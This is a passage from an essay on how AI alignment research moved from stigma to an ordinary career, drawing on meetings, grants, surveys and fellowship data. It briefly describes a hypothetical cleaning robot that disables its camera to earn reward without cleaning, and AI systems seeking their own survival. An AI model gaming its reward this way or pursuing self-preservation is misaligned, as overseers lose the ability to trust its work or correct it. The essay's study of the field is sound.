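The book therefore made the subject famous, but not respectable among the people whose help it most needed. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes how the objections changed. People first said that only "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. When famous scientists and businesspeople expressed concern, the objection became that no real AI experts were concerned.

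### The Puerto Rico meeting

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI experts together in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The organizers had considerable standing in the field. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists among them all three founders of DeepMind, both chairs of the AAAI panel, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who had written the standard AI textbook. Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the same discussion panel. The organizers kept journalists out and banned participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission, so that sceptical or worried experts could speak without public embarrassment.

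MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, went to the Puerto Rico conference expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous. Instead he found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there were serious challenges ahead. Pluralistic ignorance may have ended once people talked openly, but the organizers had also chosen the guests, and researchers who thought the whole subject absurd had little reason to attend.

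After the meeting, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The wording was mild enough that someone who rejected Bostrom's conclusions could sign it. Krueger thought the accompanying list of research priorities lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support.

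Musk then gave $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, says that seeing so many leading researchers agree moved Musk to donate. He already feared AI and had spoken at the meeting, so the letter may have affected the timing more than the decision. Still, this is a rare case of a donor publicly citing scientists' endorsement as a reason for giving.

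Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and 37 shared about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an average of roughly $190,000 each for up to three years. That was enough for a doctoral student or part of a postdoc's salary. Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, both members of the AAAI panel, won grants. MIRI received $300,000, about 4% of the total, so most of the money went to people with established reputations elsewhere. The largest award described in these accounts was about £1 million for the Oxford and Cambridge centres, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

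The applications are good evidence that money had been a barrier. A year earlier, fewer than five people had worked on alignment full-time, and researchers can't acquire new skills or interests within a few months. But the figure overstates how many people already wanted to do alignment research, because the programme also covered law, economics and systems that explain their decisions. Some applicants were presumably doing such work already. The grants also came with endorsements and a much broader definition of the subject, so we can't tell how many people would have applied for the same money under MIRI's name.

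### Making the problems ordinary

By 2016 the hostility was weaker than safety advocates had feared. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky describes asking 35 AI researchers for private conversations and making a particular effort to find critics. He and his colleagues had spoken to 25 of them and found fewer strong sceptics than they expected. A couple were highly sceptical, and a few prominent researchers who might also have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Even if all ten researchers they had not spoken to were strong sceptics, the total would be about a third of the 35.

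Most of the 25 had not thought much about the risks. Karnofsky believed that AI research, "culturally and institutionally", gave people little incentive to do so. He had also long doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, and thought it would be hard to build a research community without concrete technical problems.

That June, Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot might knock over a vase because that was faster than cleaning around it, or switch off its camera so that it saw no mess and collected its reward. It might need more human feedback than anyone had time to give. It might also try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they were dangerous. For each problem,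 the paper reviewed existing research and suggested experiments. It argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

The robot that switches off its camera has the same flaw as Wiener's bottle factory, because it pursues what its designers specified rather than what they wanted. But a student in 2016 could build a small simulation of the robot, try to fix the flaw and publish the result. Being able to do this answered Ng's objection that there was nothing productive to do, and partly answered the critics' complaint that the ideas were untestable. It didn't show that solutions for a cleaning robot would work for a superintelligent machine.

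The paper also let people work on safety without mentioning extinction. Like "technosignatures", the new description may have both spared researchers embarrassment and given them better-defined problems. The first papers by newcomers who cited it could help show which mattered more. Newcomers who took up the suggested experiments were probably attracted by the technical content, while those who continued their earlier research under a new name were probably responding to the label.

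Paid jobs in AI safety followed. Musk and others had founded OpenAI in December 2015 with safety among its stated aims, and Russell opened a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016. DeepMind had its own safety team under Legg. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that would have been hard to specify in code. OpenAI later used the same approach to help turn a language model into ChatGPT. Once safety research had produced something companies could sell, researchers could make a career of it without believing in catastrophe or having colleagues who did.

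### The 2023 statement

The topic could still make people laugh in public. In March 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and she couldn't suppress her laughter (Krueger, 2023, *Facing AI extinction*).

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. A student who worried about extinction could now point out that the most cited researchers in the field did too.

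Ng was unconvinced and replied with a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* Not all newspapers changed their tone either. Price (2023) describes a *Washington Post* article from that summer that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

The statement probably revealed a recent change of opinion more than long-hidden agreement. Hinton and Bengio had only recently become worried, according to TIME, and before that they had openly dismissed Legg's forecast. In Kuran's terms, private opinion shifted first, and the statement then made the shift visible. It helped people who already agreed to say so, but it came too late to have changed the leading signatories' minds.

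### Better machines or better advocacy?

The most obvious explanation for the change is that AI improved. Selman gives this explanation in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting. He recalls that the AAAI panel in 2009 found warnings from outside AI too alarmist, but that five years later many researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. At least six of the panel's 25 members helped organize or attended the Puerto Rico meeting, so some of the 2009 sceptics took part in the field's breakthrough.

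Bengio's case also supports this explanation. Krueger put the main arguments to him at length in 2015, and he rejected them. By 2023 the arguments were much the same, but ChatGPT existed. Bengio changed his mind because AI had become more capable, though earlier advocacy may have prepared him to do so.

Deep learning had also recently lost a bad reputation. Krueger remembers a 2009 lecture that ended with the conventional wisdom that neural networks "don't work". In 2012 Hinton's team used a neural network to win an image-recognition contest by a huge margin, and the field quickly became competitive. Deep learning didn't need celebrity support or a carefully worded letter to gain acceptance, because anyone could check the result.

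AI was also growing quickly as a profession. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that attendance at one of the main conferences almost doubled in a year, to nearly 4,000. If safety research had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from fewer than five full-time researchers to fewer than ten. The 37 funded teams suggest that it grew much more than that, even allowing for the programme's broad definition of safety research.

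Better machines are therefore the main reason that experts came to believe in the danger, but researchers who believed in it still needed jobs and problems to work on. When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, a student who agreed with them could already find supervisors, employers and hundreds of papers to build on. The grants, *Concrete Problems* and the company teams had created most of that. The Cambridge centre contributed less directly, by helping to pay for the Puerto Rico meeting.

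### Reputational costs in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, technical alignment research is an ordinary career choice, at least within AI. Other choices still carry penalties, some of them new.

The word "safety" became politically awkward in 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, the US vice president, JD Vance, said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British change hardly looks like a retreat from the subject, because the renamed institute launched a £15 million alignment research fund in July. The British government chose a name that fewer people opposed, as NASA did with its search for alien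 signals.

People who say that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe face another penalty. Critics call them "doomers". Krueger says nobody was using that label in 2015, and he has since put it in the title of his memoir. The label depends on what a person predicts, so an engineer who studies how to monitor AI systems can usually avoid it by not making forecasts. Climate scientists who sounded alarmed ran a similar risk after 1988.

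Many people in AI now accept the risk of taking a public position on safety. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In Granovetter's model, each signature makes the next one easier. An employer would also find it hard to punish so many people at once. But the letter doesn't show that employees could safely make stronger demands, such as for a halt.

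People in the field also disagree about which employers are respectable. In October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to staff at the companies building the most advanced systems. Newcomers to AI safety in 2015 worried that machine-learning colleagues would think they were foolish, whereas newcomers in 2026 may worry that other safety researchers will think they are complicit if they take one of the best-paid jobs in the field. An endorsement from a famous scientist won't remove this moral disapproval when some famous scientists share it.

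Insiders who criticize the field have faced consequences for longer. Around the end of 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper arguing that research on existential risk lacked a rigorous method. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer writes that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, and that people disagreed about whether donors would stop funding them and their institutions. This is one side's account, but a few donors paid for much of the field, so a junior researcher had good reason to care what those donors thought, as psychedelic researchers did when a company's approval was at stake.

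Research on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, now has a reputation similar to the one AI safety had around 2014. The philosopher David Chalmers gave it some eminent support by co-writing *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). Anthropic hired a welfare researcher the same year and announced a research programme in April 2025. But there is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious, so critics can raise the same objection that Ng once raised about alignment.

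Critics of AI welfare research also object on moral grounds. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, helped organize the Puerto Rico meeting and now leads Microsoft's consumer AI work. In an August 2025 essay, he called the study of AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", because he feared it would encourage people to believe that their chatbots were conscious. Better AI should have made both alignment and welfare seem more urgent, since newer systems can act independently and talk convincingly about their feelings. Yet companies already had large alignment teams by the time any major AI company had a full-time welfare post. Stigma may explain some of that gap, but companies also need AI systems that follow instructions, and have much less to gain from learning that those systems can suffer.

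## What surveys and training programmes show about recruiting alignment researchers

AI researchers can now work on alignment without seeming eccentric, but most still work on something else. In interviews and surveys since 2022, few have given ridicule as the reason. More often, researchers have said that they had their own research to do, knew of no alignment problem suited to their skills, or needed to publish. Meanwhile, training programmes turn away most of the young people who apply.

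### What researchers said in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked 55 of them whether they would work on it, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. The others mostly had different priorities or skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing AI systems.

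Embarrassment was not among the main reasons, though people may not notice or admit that they fear their colleagues' opinion. The share who were interested, 13 out of 55, is also probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. If none of the 42 people Gates didn't ask were interested, the true share was 13%.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, found clearer signs of a reputational cost. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, had discussed AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, mostly other doctoral students. They knew that many academics saw the field as "not serious" or "too abstract", and worried that they would not be able to publish. They often cared most about how to combine safety research with an academic career. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely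 changed what they worked on.

These were informal conversations with someone who wanted to interest people in alignment research. They also didn't separate stigma from the risk of changing fields. A student whose colleagues respect alignment research still takes a risk by switching to it halfway through a doctorate, because she has to learn a new literature and may have nothing to publish for a year.

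*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* found little pluralistic ignorance about advanced AI. Of the 327 language-processing specialists whose answers it reports, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, should be a significant priority for their field. The specialists' guesses about their colleagues' views were close to the truth. Publishing the true level of support worked on the men in Riyadh, but it would probably have done little here because there was little hidden support to reveal.

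The same specialists also badly underestimated how many of their colleagues wanted the field to draw more on neighbouring sciences such as linguistics. On average they guessed 53%, when the actual figure was 82%. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* suggests that researchers do little work that draws on these sciences because few of them know how to get useful results from it. If so, researchers would need to be shown how to do the work as well as told what their colleagues think, and the same may be true of alignment.

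### Concern without much knowledge

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers, publishing the results in 2024. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the survey's questions about extinction. AI Impacts's *FAQ* addresses a different concern, that unconcerned researchers quit partway through. It calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least concerned, the median estimate would still be 5%. This calculation doesn't account for people who ignored the invitation. Still, many AI researchers evidently took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023.

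*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that asked more about people's reasons. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, but even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about 75% of the other respondents did too.

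Many of the same people doubted the matter was urgent. In all, 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. These are ordinary reasons to work on something else. Field didn't ask whether respondents feared their colleagues' reactions, so the survey doesn't measure stigma directly. But if three-quarters of the researchers outside safety think the subject deserves concern, a student who takes it up probably won't find that everyone around her thinks it foolish.

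Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew this idea better were less likely to think people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of the correlation may arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

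Field's survey included an experiment that tests the suggestion better. Each respondent read one of four articles, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None clearly changed people's opinions. Only 87 respondents got past this stage, or about 22 per article, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives little reason to expect that sending sceptics something to read will persuade many of them.

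### Seventeen applicants for each place

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months. In summer 2026 it had roughly 100 mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for that cohort:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
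| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS was much easier to enter in summer 2022, when it accepted a third of its applicants. Demand has grown since. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 1,184 for its sixth cohort to 2,210 for its tenth, with some falls in between. The share of applicants with doctoral-level education also rose, from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, so the newer applicants were not obviously weaker on paper.

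A shortage of willing junior researchers is not limiting the field's growth. Some applicants presumably want a stipend and a line on their CV more than a career in alignment, and many could not do the research. But even if only one in ten of the 2,077 people who received no offer could do useful work, that would be about 208 people, far more than the whole cohort.

These figures don't show how many people never applied because of the field's reputation, but they do limit how large the effect could be. If stigma still put off half of all potential applicants, removing it would double applications to about 4,400, but 126 people would still get offers. The larger pool would let mentors choose stronger fellows. If talent for the work follows a bell curve, the people put off resemble those who apply, and mentors choose perfectly, the average fellow would go from about 2.0 to about 2.3 standard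 deviations above the average applicant. Doubling the places instead would train twice as many fellows, who would average about 1.7.

More places require more supervision, but willing mentors are not scarce either. MATS accepted only 27% of the researchers who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 programme. The shortage must be of mentors MATS considers good enough, or of money and staff to support more of them.

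Programmes can expand when they have funding. Anthropic planned to have 10 to 15 fellows in its pilot fellowship, but has taken more than 200 since early 2025. SPAR, a part-time remote programme without stipends, accepted about 300 people in one recent round. Some people probably apply to several programmes, so adding up applications would overstate the number of candidates.

### Jobs after the fellowship

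Many people who complete fellowships go on to work in the field. According to MATS, 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Anthropic has hired more than 35% of the fellows from its past cohorts to work full-time on safety, and over 65% of all its fellows have published research from their fellowship.

The fellowships' own contribution is harder to measure, because both programmes choose people who were already likely to do well. For MATS, the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list, whom mentors had ranked below those who received offers, are a good comparison group. If 75% of the fellows and 70% of the people who never got off the waiting list were working in the field two years later, the fellowship would have made little difference to whether people entered it. If only 30% of that waiting-list group were working in the field, the fellowship's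 effect would have been large.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people were working full-time on technical safety in September 2025, and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical posts had grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, the field would add about 130 technical posts in the following year, roughly enough for one cohort of MATS, which now runs more than one a year.

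The count is certainly too low, because it covers organizations known for safety work and, as an academic pointed out in reply, misses many university researchers who don't call their work safety research. But if programmes keep expanding faster than employers, the main shortage will be of jobs rather than fellowship places. There is no clear sign of this yet. MATS reports that 80% of fellows who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, compared with 75% of all who finished before 2026, but the second figure includes more recent fellows, who have had less time to find work.

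### What still discourages senior academics

Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive of AI safety, although he had talked to only a handful. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* similarly found more sympathy for alignment among researchers with five years' experience or less. Hobbhahn suggested that senior academics were dismissive because they owe their status to their present subject, had little reason to defer to a student, and had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing. The last of these was a reasonable ground for doubt, at least in 2022.

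Alignment's standing in universities has since improved. In Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no trouble finding students for it.

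Saphra describes suspicion of the people as much as the subject, and some of it remains. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum that also hosts posts on transhumanism. Krueger has written there that some claims made on the forum lead established academics to think its users are confident and ignorant. A professor can avoid the association by publishing at ordinary machine-learning conferences. Hobbhahn found that academics took papers seriously even before peer review but tended to ignore blog posts. But the professor then has to write for conference reviewers, and many of the people who know her subject best read other things. Some of them think conferences are too slow for a field that changes every few months.

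Money is another obstacle. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organizations in the field depend on a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Universities can't afford to train the most advanced models, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Even a professor who accepts the case for alignment may lose her students to a company or join one herself.

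Many established academics study the dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, and 102 of the 227 who named a type of employer worked at universities. But nearly all the experts had at least two years' experience working on AI risk, so the study can't show what keeps others out.

There is even less evidence on tenure and grants. Researchers could ask a random half of a sample of computer science professors how they would vote on tenure for a colleague with good publications on alignment, and ask the other half about a colleague with an equally good record in another branch of AI. The earlier survey on UFO research showed that some professors will answer questions about tenure votes, though few of those contacted replied.

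### Testing the usual advice

Hobbhahn advises starting with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what an AI model is doing internally, and raising extinction later. When he began with extinction, people took him less seriously, and some thought he wanted attention. Gates's interviews support part of this advice, since the researchers potentially interested in alignment wanted specific problems that suited their skills.

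However, neither source shows that technical framing brings more people into the field. Hobbhahn noticed that many academics preferred to relabel their existing research as safety rather than change it, and a purely technical pitch makes that easier. One reader of his post warned that people who never hear about extinction will keep misunderstanding what the field is for. It is sensible to mention the technical problem first and then extinction, but this advice is based on one person's experience.

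Changing the field's name has even less support. Hobbhahn thought the name mattered much less than the arguments that followed, although he often met people who assumed that "AI safety" meant fairness or self-driving cars. MATS used to stand for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". According to Transformer, applications had already grown about twentyfold in three years under the old name, so the new name can't explain most of the demand.

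Nobody appears to have tested whether a prestigious host attracts better recruits. MATS and Anthropic are well known, but they also offer mentors, contacts and pay. MATS gives fellows in its next cohort a $19,200 stipend, free housing and money for computing. With 17 applicants for each place, a more famous host would mostly increase the number of applicants. Prestige might matter more to a professor who worries about what her department will think.

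The evidence for personal contact is somewhat better. When Gates's team contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Field's articles had no clear effect, perhaps because readers can't ask an article questions. But Gates's study had no comparison group, some of the new actions may have been small, and people may exaggerate to please an interviewer. An organizer with a list of 200 doctoral students could test the effect of personal contact by inviting a random 100 to talk with an alignment researcher, then comparing how many in each half applied for a fellowship within a year.

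Fellowships have the best record, even without a comparison group, because they provide things the interviewees said they lacked, including a specific problem to work on. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. Fellows also reported fewer obstacles to a safety career afterwards. Mentors predicted that 41% of the fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI safety team within a year.

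### Recruits who don't share the aim

Few people join a field for money or status when it has little funding and seems slightly ridiculous. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement around AI safety because it would lower the quality of the field. Some people think the quality has since fallen. In late 2025, one critic publicly said that half of the people finishing the MATS training programme could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. A MATS representative disputed this, saying that fellows' technical ability had risen steadily and that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run experiments. Someone who had attended two cohorts, two years apart, thought that average quality had fallen slightly but that the earlier cohort had more very weak people.

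Money and popularity do attract people to a field. Saphra and a colleague, Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in 2024 that other language researchers were taking up a fashionable branch of safety research because there was "free pizza", students needed advisers, and funders needed people to fund.

Whether this matters depends on the job. An engineer can make a monitoring system more reliable without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who decides which dangers a team should study, or whether its company should delay a release, will probably make worse decisions if she has never thought about the worst outcomes. Another participant in the 2025 argument valued a different motive, the desire to understand deeply how intelligence works, and saw little sign of it in the projects at a recent MATS showcase. The pressure to produce visible results in three months may partly explain this.

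Stigma would also be a poor way to select for commitment. It keeps out committed people who need a steady career, and lets in people who don't notice or care what colleagues think. Programmes can instead ask applicants directly about their commitment. Both sides of the argument over whether commitment has declined are currently relying on impressions. To find out, MATS could have fellows in each cohort write a page on the best arguments for and against worrying about AI, and have outsiders mark the pages without knowing which cohort they came from.

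### Could recruiting for safety speed up AI?

People who enter AI through safety may end up making AI more powerful. One critic argues that concern about AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that recruitment efforts have therefore probably done more harm than good so far. Safety research can also improve products, as learning from human feedback did for ChatGPT. The boundary between safety jobs and other AI jobs is not always clear either. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems performance alongside one in AI safety.

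*How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) estimates that one additional safety researcher makes up for five to ten additional capabilities researchers. Careers data from MATS suggest that its former fellows hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. At that ratio, the programme would do net harm only if a safety researcher did less than an eighth as much good as a capabilities researcher did harm.

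The estimate of five to ten is an opinion, and a defender of the programme later estimated closer to 100. The ratio of eight to one is based on job titles, so it doesn't account for safety research that speeds up AI. A single former fellow who founded a leading AI company could also have more effect than hundreds of others.

*AI safety undervalues founders* replies that holding back doesn't slow anyone else down. After the 2022 memo urged restraint, the leading AI companies kept growing two- or threefold a year. This is a good argument against keeping safety programmes small, because the companies can hire from all of computer science, but it doesn't help decide which projects to fund. For that, programmes could publish what kind of work their former fellows do and for whom, and ask reviewers to judge before a project starts whether its results would mainly make AI safer or more capable.
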